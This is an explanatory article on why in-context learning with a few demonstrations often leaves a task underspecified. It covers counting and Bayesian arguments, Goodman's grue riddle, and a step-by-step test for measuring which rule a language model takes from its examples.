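# Why in-context learning is limited as a general way to teach a language model a task

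## What in-context learning is and why its use as a general method is doubted

In-context learning is a way of giving a language model a task by placing material about the task, usually a few worked examples, in the text that the model reads. The model's parameters don't change. The model reads the examples and a new case, then continues the text, and when the method works, the continuation follows the same pattern as the examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name when it introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) argued that the method has problems as a general-purpose way of teaching a model. A prompt holds few examples, and these can fit many different rules, so the model may follow a rule that the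 user didn't intend.

### How a prompt carries a task

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It processes text in units called *tokens*. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens of English are about 75 words. The *prompt* is the text a user gives the model. A *demonstration* is an example in the prompt that pairs an input with the output the user wants for it.

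The *context window* is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Demonstrations, the new case and the model's own answer all have to fit inside it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, likens it to a working memory, as against the far larger body of text on which the model trained. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. (Today's leading Claude models take up to a million, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the reckoning in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.)

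A model stores what it retains from training in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A user can convey a task to the model in two ways. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect lasts only as long as the material stays in the context. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes the weights for every later prompt. Prompting appeals mainly because it takes only a few minutes of typing, while fine-tuning requires a dataset and a training run.

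The same demonstrations can affect a base model and an instruction-tuned model differently. A *base model* has trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with a second question, since many web pages are lists of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed this problem to the difference between predicting the next token of a web page and doing what the user asked. They addressed it by training the model further, in three steps. First, they trained GPT-3 on good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the first model trained to produce outputs that the second would score highly. A model given this sort of training is an *instruction-tuned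 model*. OpenAI called its version InstructGPT and reported in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that, by January 2022, it was the default for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to act on the user's intention, including both what the user says outright and what goes without saying, such as not making things up. *User intent* here likewise means what the person wants done, including whatever they did not write down. A prompt made only of demonstrations never states the task, so nearly all of the user's intent can be unwritten.

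### What GPT-3 led people to hope

Before GPT-3, getting strong performance on a language task usually meant fine-tuning a pretrained model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task, so each new task needed its own dataset. Brown and colleagues contrasted this with people, who can usually make a decent start on a new task from one sentence of instruction or a couple of examples. They tested GPT-3 under three conditions, without changing its weights in any of them. In the *few-shot* condition, the prompt contained as many demonstrations as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. In the *one-shot* condition it contained one demonstration, and in the *zero-shot* condition only an instruction in words.

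The hope was that one model could do any task without further training. In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to its models through a general-purpose interface for "virtually any English language task", which customers could "program" with just a few examples (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI added that success would vary with the complexity of the task.

Brown and colleagues also wanted to move away from fine-tuning because a large model trained on a narrow dataset can come to rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in that dataset but is not what the task is about (a *spurious correlation*). They expected few-shot prompting to reduce this risk. In 2023, researchers raised the concern that a similar problem occurs within the prompt, where the "dataset" may be sixteen lines long.

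Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only uses them to recognise a task it met in training. They thought the answer could lie anywhere between the two and could differ from task to task. This matters to a user with an unusual task, because if demonstrations mostly help the model pick a familiar task, it may apply a familiar rule instead of the similar but unfamiliar one the user is demonstrating.

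### One prompt, two rules

Si and colleagues illustrate the doubt with a small classification task. The prompt shows positive film reviews labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labeled 0. The table below follows their pattern with invented reviews.

| Review | Label | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tender, funny film with a superb lead. | 1 | positive | film |
| I left the cinema wanting to see it again. | 1 | positive | film |
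| Cold soup, and the waiter forgot us twice. | 0 | negative | restaurant |
| Overpriced, and the fish was dry. | 0 | negative | restaurant |
| The noodles were perfect and the staff kind. | ? | positive | restaurant |

A *candidate rule* is any rule that gives the right output for every demonstration. At least two candidate rules fit the four labelled rows here, "label 1 if the review is positive" and "label 1 if the review is about a film". They disagree on the last row, where the sentiment rule gives 1 and the topic rule gives 0. A *disambiguating example* is an input like this one, on which two candidate rules give different outputs. A prompt is *underspecified* when it fits two or more candidate rules that disagree on new inputs.

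In symbols, let $h_1$ stand for the sentiment rule and $h_2$ for the topic rule, each of which turns a review $x$ into a 0 or a 1. The demonstrations are underspecified between the two rules because every pair of a review $x$ and a label $y$ in the prompt satisfies

$$y = h_1(x) = h_2(x),$$

while for some other reviews $h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)$.

The model has to answer all the same. In the plainest format that Si and colleagues use, each demonstration consists of the word "Input:", the review, the word "Label:" and then the digit. The new review comes last, and the prompt breaks off after its "Label:". The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the prediction is whichever digit gets the higher one:

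$$f(x_{\text{test}}; D) = \arg\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \; p_\theta\big(v(y) \mid c(D, x_{\text{test}})\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x_{\text{test}}$ the new review, $c(D, x_{\text{test}})$ the finished prompt, $v(y)$ the text that stands for label $y$ (in this case "0" or "1"), and $p_\theta$ the probability under a model with weights $\theta$. Prompting changes $D$ and fine-tuning changes $\theta$. The rule does not appear in the formula, and this format does not let the model answer "I can't tell which you mean". One of the two digits will get the higher probability, and the user will see an answer that looks as confident as any other.

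If the model consistently goes by sentiment on such inputs, it has a *feature bias* towards sentiment, meaning it tends to follow sentiment rather than another feature when both predict the demonstrated outputs equally well. This isn't an error in itself, because the same prompt could come from an editor who wants to find unhappy customers, and so means sentiment, or from a website owner who wants to separate film posts from food posts, and so means topic. Neither is likely to notice that the demonstrations also fit the other rule, because someone who already has a rule in mind will see every demonstration as an obvious instance of it.

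### The argument of 2023

Si and colleagues draw a general conclusion about the method from this example. Their reasoning, spread over the paper's opening pages, has five steps.

1. The context window admits only a small number of demonstrations. They give 16 as an example.
2. So small a number leaves most tasks highly underspecified.
3. In-context learning can then succeed only if the model has a bias that happens to match the intended task, or if the user has some way of imposing a suitable bias without adding more examples. An instruction might do it, or label words that hint at the task, such as "positive" and "negative" in place of 1 and 0.
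4. Imposing a bias works poorly when the model already has a strong bias towards some other feature.
5. Simple prompting therefore cannot systematically align a model with what its user intends.

The "bias" in steps 3 and 4 is *inductive bias*, the machine-learning term for whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Feature bias is one kind. The term is not a criticism, because a learner with no such preference could not generalize from examples to new cases.

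The word "systematically" is important in step 5, because the argument is compatible with in-context learning often working well. Si and colleagues grant that a strong bias helps when it points the right way, since it lets a model generalise from a handful of examples. They object that the user of an arbitrary task cannot count on this. In-context learning is therefore useful when the task is the one the model would have guessed anyway, but it is hardly a general method.

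Step 1 reflects the small context windows of the models of the time. Sixteen demonstrations in a window of GPT-3's size get at most 128 tokens each, a little under a hundred words, which is tight for a film review and far too short for a contract. Larger windows weaken this step, but not necessarily step 2. A thousand more positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews would not help answer the question in the table, but one or two negative film reviews with the label 1 would. Step 2 therefore depends on which examples the user supplies as well as on how many.

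Step 4 is an empirical claim based on experiments that Si and colleagues ran in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, a base model and an instruction-tuned one. Later models might behave differently. The conclusion covers only simple prompting. It doesn't apply when a model asks the user which rule they meant, or when a developer changes the weights.

The worry has persisted even as context windows have grown longer. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* tells developers always to accompany examples with clear instructions, because models may otherwise pick up unintended patterns from them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends varying the examples for the same reason, though it also ranks examples among the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of an answer. These are vendors' recommendations, not measurements, but both companies include the warning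 despite having good reason to make their products sound easy to instruct.

### Two failures that look alike

Suppose the user means topic, and the model labels the praise of the noodles 1. There are two possible explanations, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

The examples may not determine the rule. The prompt contains only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, so the answer 1 is consistent with everything the user showed. A careful person given the same prompt might also have answered 1. The prompt lacks information that only the user has.

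Even when the examples settle the rule, the model may not follow it. Suppose the user replaces half of the demonstrations with panned films labelled 1 and praised restaurants labelled 0. Labelling by topic now fits every demonstration and labelling by sentiment fits only half, yet the model still labels by sentiment. Si and colleagues allow for this case when they write that such models "may fail to exploit the information provided in the demonstrations". The cause could be a strong *prior*, which is how likely a learner considers each rule before it sees the demonstrations. The model could also be unable to apply the rule. For example, a user who wants reviews sorted by whether they run past 40 words needs the model to judge length accurately, and no choice of examples guarantees that it can.

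Si and colleagues do not fully separate the two failures, since steps 1 to 3 of the argument concern the first and step 4 can involve either. The more recent *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) provides terms for the first failure. It distinguishes "ambiguous" demonstrations, which several plausible rules explain, from "identifying" ones, which more strongly pin down a single rule, and compares the two while holding the prompt template, the number of demonstrations and the source of the test questions fixed. Even identifying demonstrations single out a rule only among the alternatives that someone has thought of. For example, the revised review prompt rules out sentiment, but it might still fit "label 1 if the text mentions a screen".

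The two failures need different repairs. In the first, the user has to add something that distinguishes the possible rules, such as a better example, a sentence of explanation or an answer to a question. In the second, the prompt already contains that information, and more of it may or may not help; the user may have to state the rule outright, use a different model or turn to training. To tell which failure has occurred, the user has to examine the prompt before the model, listing the rules a reasonable reader might infer and checking each against every demonstration. If more than one rule fits them all, the prompt is underspecified, however good the model is. Correct answers on inputs that resemble the demonstrations don't rule this out, because a model that labels by sentiment will get every positive film review right even if the user wanted labels by topic.

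By the end, the reader should be able to run this check on their own prompt and build a few test inputs that show which rule a model has taken from it. They should also be able to judge whether better examples, added words, a far longer prompt, a clarifying question or training is likely to fix the problem.

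## Why a few examples leave the task open

Sixteen demonstrations can be plenty or far too few, depending on how many rules the user might have meant and how often those rules give the same answer.

### Counting the rules that survive

Suppose a review can have any of 1,000 yes-or-no features: it is positive, it is about a film, it mentions a price, it ends in an exclamation mark, and so on. The user wants the label 1 for reviews that have one particular feature, which leaves 999 rival rules. Suppose also that each feature holds for half of all reviews, and that knowing one feature tells you nothing about the others. A random review, correctly labelled, then agrees with any given rival half the time. Each demonstration removes about half of the rivals still standing, so $n$ demonstrations cut $M$ rivals to an expected

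$$\frac{M}{2^n}.$$

With 16 demonstrations, an average of about 0.015 of 999 rivals remain, so more than 98 prompts out of 100 leave no rival. If there were a million rivals, about 15 would remain, but 30 demonstrations would reduce that to about 0.001. By this count, the claim by Si and colleagues that so few examples leave most tasks highly underspecified looks too pessimistic.

The rival rules that cause trouble are usually close variants of the intended one, but the count assumes they are unrelated to it. If the user means "positive", the rivals include "positive and mentions a price" and "positive or mentions a price". The same 1,000 features give 999 rules of the "and" type and 999 of the "or" type. Each of them agrees with the user's rule on three reviews out of four, so about 20 of these 1,998 rules still fit after 16 random demonstrations.

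If two rules agree on a fraction $a$ of inputs, the chance that at least one of $n$ random examples separates them is $1-a^n$.

| How often the two rules agree | Chance that 16 random examples separate them | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.99% | 5 |
| 75% | 99% | 11 |
| 95% | 56% | 59 |
| 99% | 15% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 2,995 |
| 100% | 0% | no number is enough |

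If two rules agree on 99.9% of inputs, mistaking one for the other causes only one wrong answer in a thousand, provided that new inputs come from the same source. Random examples are good at ruling out the rules that would cause the most errors. Suppose 999 rival rules each differ from the user's rule on at least 5% of inputs. However the rivals are related, there is at least a 95% chance that 194 random examples will rule out all of them.

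That reassurance no longer holds when the new inputs come from a different source. For example, a user's film reviews might all come from a page of critics' favourites and the restaurant reviews from a complaints inbox. Sentiment and topic then agree on every review the user has, as in the last row of the table, and nothing looks wrong until the first negative film review arrives. A user who thinks of the topic rule in time can exclude it with one negative film review labelled 1.

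In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) also note that more examples gradually reveal the intended feature only if the features are sufficiently decorrelated. Their test set, AmbiBench, meets this condition by design. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, and its label, X or Y, could depend on either. Later sentences vary the two features, so the task is almost certainly clear by the twentieth example. The study compared models and people with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples single out one feature and then makes no mistakes. Every model and the human participants fell well short of this ideal.

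### Weighing rules instead of counting them

The counting argument treats every rule as equally plausible until an example kills it. A more realistic learner starts out thinking some rules likelier than others and also allows for mistakes in the labels. *Bayes' rule* says how such a learner should revise its opinion. The probability of a task $t$ after seeing the demonstrations $D$ is proportional to its prior times its *likelihood*, which is how probable the task makes those demonstrations:

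$$P(t \mid D) \;\propto\; P(t)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i, y_i \mid t).$$

A learner might consider labelling by sentiment 99 times as likely as labelling by topic, and expect one label in ten to be wrong. The user, who means topic, shows it a negative film review labelled 1. This label is correct if the task is topic and wrong if the task is sentiment, so its probability is 0.9 under topic and 0.1 under sentiment. The example therefore multiplies the odds for topic by 9.

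| Disambiguating examples shown | Odds, topic to sentiment | Probability of topic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 to 11 | 8% |
| 2 | 9 to 11 | 45% |
| 3 | 81 to 11 | 88% |
| 4 | 729 to 11 | 98.5% |

A praised film labelled 1 is equally probable under both rules, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and changes nothing.

The learner's prior matters less here than one might expect. If it had started at 9,999 to 1, five disambiguating examples would have been enough to make topic the likelier rule, where 99 to 1 takes three. Distrust of the labels is more expensive. A learner that expects four labels in ten to be wrong multiplies the odds by only 1.5 each time and needs 12 examples to get past even from 99 to 1. So a model that still goes by sentiment after two disambiguating examples hasn't necessarily ignored them; like this learner, it could be treating them as probable typing errors.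 (How real models respond to such examples is a matter for experiment, and comes up under steering.)

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reason why a model trained to predict text can learn from examples in its prompt. Documents tend to be coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and training rewards it for doing so. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" doesn't read like an ordinary document, but the model can use the same kind of inference to identify what the lines have in common and predict "Polish".

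They call the hidden property of a document its *concept*, $\theta$. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows from training, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

$$p(y \mid S_n, x) = \int p(y \mid S_n, x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid S_n, x)\; d\theta,$$

where $S_n$ is the set of $n$ demonstrations and $x$ the new input. Relative to the concept behind the prompt, $\theta^*$, every other concept carries a weight proportional to its prior times $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$. Here $r_n(\theta)$ is the logarithm of how much better or worse $\theta$ predicts the whole prompt than $\theta^*$ does, divided by the number of demonstrations. If it settles at a negative number, the weight of the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate.

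It does settle there under a condition that Xie and colleagues call *distinguishability*. Within each example, the two concepts must predict text different enough to outweigh the confusion caused by unrelated lines following one another in the prompt. Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, the model's predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples goes to infinity. The words of the inputs also count as evidence, so longer examples help. If two concepts are too alike to meet the condition, the error still falls as the examples get longer. The reason is much the same as in the table above. Concepts that are hard to tell apart mostly give the same answers.

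The theory was tested on small networks trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The product in Bayes' rule above does not depend on order, so real networks follow the ideal only loosely. The theory assumes a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly.

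### How fast examples can identify a task

Proofs in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* put a speed on this process. They require that any two tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ differ in the demonstrations they generate. The measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average amount by which a demonstration from the first task favours that task over the second, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{t_1}\,\|\,P_{t_2}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{t_1}}\!\left[\log \frac{P_{t_1}(x,y)}{P_{t_2}(x,y)}\right] > 0.$$

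In the review example, a disambiguating example usually adds $\log 9$ to the log odds for topic, but one time in ten its label is wrong and it subtracts $\log 9$. The average gain is $0.8 \log 9$, or about 1.76. If only one review in 20 is disambiguating, a random review adds 0.088 on average, and it takes about 52 reviews to cancel prior odds of 99 to 1 against topic. If no review is disambiguating and the inputs are equally likely under both tasks, the divergence is zero.

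When the condition holds, and the model met the intended task $t^*$ in training, then for all sufficiently large numbers of demonstrations $N$

$$\big|\,M(y \mid z) - p(y \mid x, t^*)\,\big| \;\le\; \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon_M.$$

The left side is the gap between the probability the model gives an answer after reading the prompt $z$ and that answer's probability under the right task. The rate $\alpha$ depends on the rival task that is hardest to tell from the right one. The factor $\beta$ contains whatever doesn't change with $N$, including the prior. The term $\varepsilon_M$ is the distance between the actual model and an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and more demonstrations don't necessarily reduce it.

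The theorem guarantees fast identification when every rival task can be distinguished, while Si and colleagues are concerned with prompts where one can't, so the two results don't conflict. $\alpha$ matters to users because it depends on which examples they choose. The prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?" doesn't determine whether the answer should be the capital or the largest city, and adding more countries whose capital is also their largest city would leave $\alpha$ near zero. The examples "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals immediately.

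An experiment with arithmetic modulo 17 (where numbers wrap round to 0 after 16) isolates the effect. The task is addition, and the alternatives are subtraction and multiplication. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three, so it doesn't help identify the task, while 242 other pairs give three different answers. The experimenters mixed the two kinds so they could set the exact share of examples that identify the task. They then compared an ideal Bayesian reasoner with five small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained to infer the task.

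| Demonstrations | Ideal reasoner's error, 25% identifying | Transformers' error, 25% identifying | Ideal reasoner's error, all identifying | Transformers' error, all identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% | 4.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 22% | 56% | 0.03% | 18% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 29% | under 0.001% | 1.4% |
| 64 | under 0.001% | 4.8% | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

The transformers benefited more from 16 examples that all identified the task than from 64 examples of which only about 16 did. The uninformative examples seem to have hindered the transformers, whereas an ideal reasoner would have ignored them.

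Two further tests used large pretrained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters. In the first test, the model had to name a country's sport, and in the second, a person linked to a company, such as its founder. For each task, the experimenters wrote ten ambiguous pairs and ten identifying ones. The identifying pairs for sports used distinctive national or traditional sports. Each prompt contained 2, 4 or 8 pairs, either all ambiguous or all identifying, and the table gives the share of correct answers.

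| Task and model | Pairs shown | Ambiguous | Identifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 235B | 2 | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| | 4 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| | 8 | 20.2% | 60.2% |
| Sports, 30B | 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% |
| | 4 | 15.1% | 41.0% |
| | 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% |
| People, 235B | 2 | 71.3% | 94.0% |
| | 4 | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| | 8 | 64.8% | 84.5% |
| People, 30B | 2 | 73.5% | 90.8% |
| | 4 | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| | 8 | 82.0% | 99.0% |

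Identifying pairs did better than ambiguous ones in all twelve comparisons. In the sports task, two identifying pairs did better than eight ambiguous ones with both models, though only narrowly with the smaller one. The theory also predicts that the advantage should grow with more pairs. It did for sports, but for people it stayed roughly level or shrank. The larger model even did worse with eight identifying pairs than with two. The two pools also contain different facts, so part of the gap may come from how closely each pool resembles the test questions. The arithmetic experiment doesn't have that problem, but its networks are tiny.

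In the same framework, a wrong or unfamiliar instruction that applies to the whole prompt shifts the odds once, and enough good examples can outweigh it. But if every demonstration carries a different misleading hint, the hints' combined effect can grow as fast as the evidence from the examples. When the larger Qwen model was given sums written with × in place of + throughout, its confidence in the right digits gradually steadied over 50 demonstrations. Its confidence still fluctuated at high demonstration counts when the sign changed at random between ×, / and −.

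### Tasks the model has never met

In the theory, a task absent from pretraining has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so the task's probability stays at zero whatever the examples are. The ideal reasoner can only blend the tasks from pretraining, and more examples bring it no closer to the new one. Xie and colleagues saw this in their artificial text, where in-context learning failed on prompts from five concepts missing from the training data.

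*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* describes a way around the problem. Small transformers learned to add 1, double, and subtract 3, all modulo 17. Performed in that order, these operations turn $x$ into $2x-1$, a task the networks never trained on. When the prompt demonstrated $2x-1$ directly, the error stayed near 96% from the first demonstration to the 64th, no better than picking one of the 17 possible answers at random. When the networks carried out the three familiar steps one at a time, with demonstrations of each step, the error fell from 46% to 0.8%. With a plan of the same length that included two unfamiliar steps, the error stayed at about 87 to 90%, so writing out intermediate steps was not enough by itself. The networks didn't have to find the plan themselves because the experimenters supplied it.

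It is hard to say how often a real user is in this position because, as Xie and colleagues point out, one can hardly check whether a large training set contains a given task. They also suggest that a model might manage some new tasks by recombining parts of old ones, such as by applying a familiar operation to unfamiliar content. A prior of exactly zero is therefore best read as the extreme case. If a task is merely rare, the odds table applies, and good examples can still outweigh the low prior.

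### Goodman's riddle and the need for a bias

Before language models existed, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for all reasoning from past cases and called it the *new riddle of induction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with emeralds. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defines a thing as *grue* if it is examined before some future time $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, so the same observations equally support "all emeralds are grue", which predicts that the next emerald first examined after $t$ will be blue. One can invent endlessly many such predicates.

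The equivalent for a prompt would be the rule "go by sentiment in the demonstrations and by topic afterwards". This rule fits every demonstration that follows sentiment. Unlike the plain topic rule, it can't be ruled out by a well-chosen example, because any example the user adds becomes a demonstration too. The counting argument looked manageable because it began with a finite list of rival rules, but Goodman's riddle shows that the rivals aren't limited to such a list.

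Whether "grue" or "green" has a date built into it depends on which words a language treats as basic. Rudolf Carnap, another philosopher, objected to "grue" roughly because its definition mentions a date. But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, "green" means "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so "green" is the word with the date in it. The form of the two languages gives no reason to prefer ours. Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*, meaning that we trust "green" because we have used it, or words that cover the same things, in many more past predictions than "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this describes how we choose our predicates and doesn't offer an ultimate justification. Entrenchment plays much the same role as a prior, which a language model gets from the regularities of its training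 text.

Every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others, because examples alone don't determine how to label new inputs. Suppose there are only 20 reviews to label as 0 or 1, and the user has labelled 16 of them. The other four can be labelled in 16 ways, each matching a different rule that fits all the user's examples. For any one of the four, eight of those rules give 1 and eight give 0, so the examples don't favour either label.

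This is the best reply to the 2023 argument, and it limits what that argument can show. Every learner faces underspecification, including a network fine-tuned on thousands of examples and a person reading the same prompt, so it can't be a special defect of in-context learning. The complaint has to be about whose bias selects among the tasks that fit the examples. An engineer who builds a classifier for one task can set much of its bias by choosing its features, but someone who writes a prompt inherits a bias from the model's training, usually without knowing what it is, and needs it to match their own.

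People often have such a match with one another. In one of AmbiBench's tests, participants saw two labelled sentences and an instruction with the crucial category blanked out, which together did not settle which feature mattered. On most tasks they scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When the hidden feature was negation (whether the sentence said "may" or "may not"), they got every answer right. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people in a way it didn't to the models. Two examples were enough to convey that task from one person to another, even though the examples also fit other tasks.

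## Finding out which rule a model took from the examples

To find out which rule a model is following, the user has to try inputs for which the candidate rules lead to different outputs. Si and colleagues based a measurement on this idea, and a user can run a small version of it with a few dozen inputs.

### Running the test

The test compares two candidate rules, $h_1$ and $h_2$.

1. Choose demonstrations on which the two rules agree, half with the label 1 and half with the label 0, and put them in random order.
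2. Collect disambiguating examples to serve as test inputs. On half of them $h_1$ should give 1 and $h_2$ should give 0, and on the other half the reverse.
3. Show the model the demonstrations followed by one test input, record the answer, and start afresh with the next input.
4. Work out the share of answers that match each rule.

Si and colleagues call this share the *h-accuracy* of a rule $h$:

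$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)].$$

Here $D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test inputs, $f(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rules disagree on every test input and there are only two labels, so each answer matches exactly one rule and the two h-accuracies add up to 1. A value of 0.5 means the model shows no preference between the two rules.

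Suppose the prompt contains eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, and the user then tests the model on 40 new reviews. The model's answers below are invented.

| Test reviews | Sentiment rule gives | Topic rule gives | Model answers 1 | Model answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 praised restaurants | 1 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| 20 panned films | 0 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

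The model's labels match the sentiment rule on 32 of the 40 reviews (18 + 14), so its h-accuracy is 0.8 for sentiment and 0.2 for topic. A user who wanted the reviews labelled by topic would get wrong labels on four out of five reviews like these, even if the model labelled every praised film and panned restaurant correctly.

The two halves of the test set need to be the same size. A model that answered 1 to everything would match sentiment on the restaurants and topic on the films, so it would score 0.5. If the user tested only praised restaurants, the same model would get a perfect score for sentiment.

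Small tests are also noisy. With 40 inputs, a model that guessed at random would score between 0.35 and 0.65 about 19 times out of 20. With 1,200 inputs, that range shrinks to about 0.47 to 0.53. Repeating the test with fresh demonstrations guards against an unlucky set of examples.

The score covers only the rules on the list. If the film reviews are longer than the restaurant reviews, a model that goes by length will look like one that goes by topic. A low score for topic could also mean that the model can't tell the topics apart. The user can check this by asking it which reviews are about films.

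### What two GPT-3 models preferred

Si and colleagues ran the test on the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, both versions of GPT-3. Each pair of rules consisted of the dataset's intended task and a rival feature such as length. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight for each label. For every pair, they drew three sets of demonstrations and averaged the results on 1,200 test inputs.

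The datasets covered four kinds of task: judging a review's sentiment, judging whether an online comment is toxic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (*entailment*), and answering a yes-or-no question about a passage. The table shows the share of answers that followed the dataset's own task, for some of the rivals.

| Dataset's own task | Rival feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
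|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | film site or restaurant site | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| | length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| | final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Entailment | genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| | words shared by the two sentences | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| | negation words | 58.1% | 65.3% |
| Yes-or-no question | "is/was" or "do/does/did" | 39.8% | 79.7% |
| | words shared with the passage | 41.1% | 71.3% |
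| Toxicity | religion mentioned | 51.4% | 42.0% |
| | words in capitals | 32.4% | 48.8% |

When the competing feature was a surface one, such as punctuation, both models almost always classified by sentiment. The exception was the film and restaurant reviews, where the base model chose sentiment about half the time and the instruction-tuned model chose it nine times out of ten. Two users who gave the same prompt to different versions of GPT-3 could therefore have ended up with different classifiers.

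On the sentence-pair tasks, the base model favoured the shallow cue in most cases. Its answers followed genre (such as government document or fiction) far more often than entailment. The instruction-tuned model favoured the dataset's own task over every alternative. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed it to similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't show that instruction tuning alone caused the difference.

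Neither model showed a clear preference for or against toxicity. On average, 46% of each model's answers followed toxicity, although the base model leaned towards capitals and length. A score near one half doesn't show that a model weighs two features evenly, because guessing gives the same result.

The percentages come from two old models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on the leading models of 2026. Anyone who needs to know the feature bias of a current model therefore has to measure it.

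### Do models pick the simplest rule?

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports the closest later experiment, which gave GPT-4 demonstrations that fitted both a simple logical rule and a more complex one. On inputs where the two rules gave different answers, GPT-4's answers matched the simple rule. When the prompts fitted only the complex rule, its answers matched that rule instead. This second condition is worth adding to any feature-bias test because it shows whether the model can apply the rule it didn't use in the first.

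Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, give reason to doubt that models always choose the simplest rule that fits. If they did, users could predict what a prompt would teach. Sun and Saparov described small invented worlds to seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. They scored each answer on whether it explained every observation and whether it was the simplest explanation. In their illustration, "all rodents are mammals" covers what a longer answer would state separately for rats and for squirrels. Both answers explain the observations, but the shorter one also applies to other rodents, such as beavers.

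All seven models did well when the world was simple and one hypothesis was missing. When several hypotheses were missing and there were more levels of categories, the models often found an explanation that worked but wasn't the simplest. GPT-5.4 did better than an older open model but still had this problem. The result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-4, because stating a hypothesis is a different task from labelling an input. But it shows that simplicity doesn't reliably predict which rule a model will take from the examples when a task has several parts.

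This sort of bias is hard to measure. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models up to 49 points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict another. The predictions were often nearly as good as those of a statistical method that knew what family the curve came from. The researchers then calculated how probable the predictions would be if the models expected smooth curves or if they expected jagged ones. For every model size, the predictions were more probable if the model expected jagged curves.

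They then ran the same analysis on a statistical learner they had built to expect smooth curves, and the analysis again favored jagged ones. The jagged assumption allows a wider range of values, so it makes many kinds of predictions look more probable. After a correction for this, smoother curves explained the models' predictions better in some cases, though a preference for curves that vary over short distances remained. The review test can also be checked by running it on a program whose rule is known. A short program that always labels by topic should score exactly 1 for topic, and if it doesn't, the test set contains a mistake.

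### Scrambling and flipping the labels

Another test keeps the example inputs but gives them wrong labels. This should ruin the answers of a model that works out the task from how inputs are paired with labels, but affect a model that only recognises a familiar task much less.

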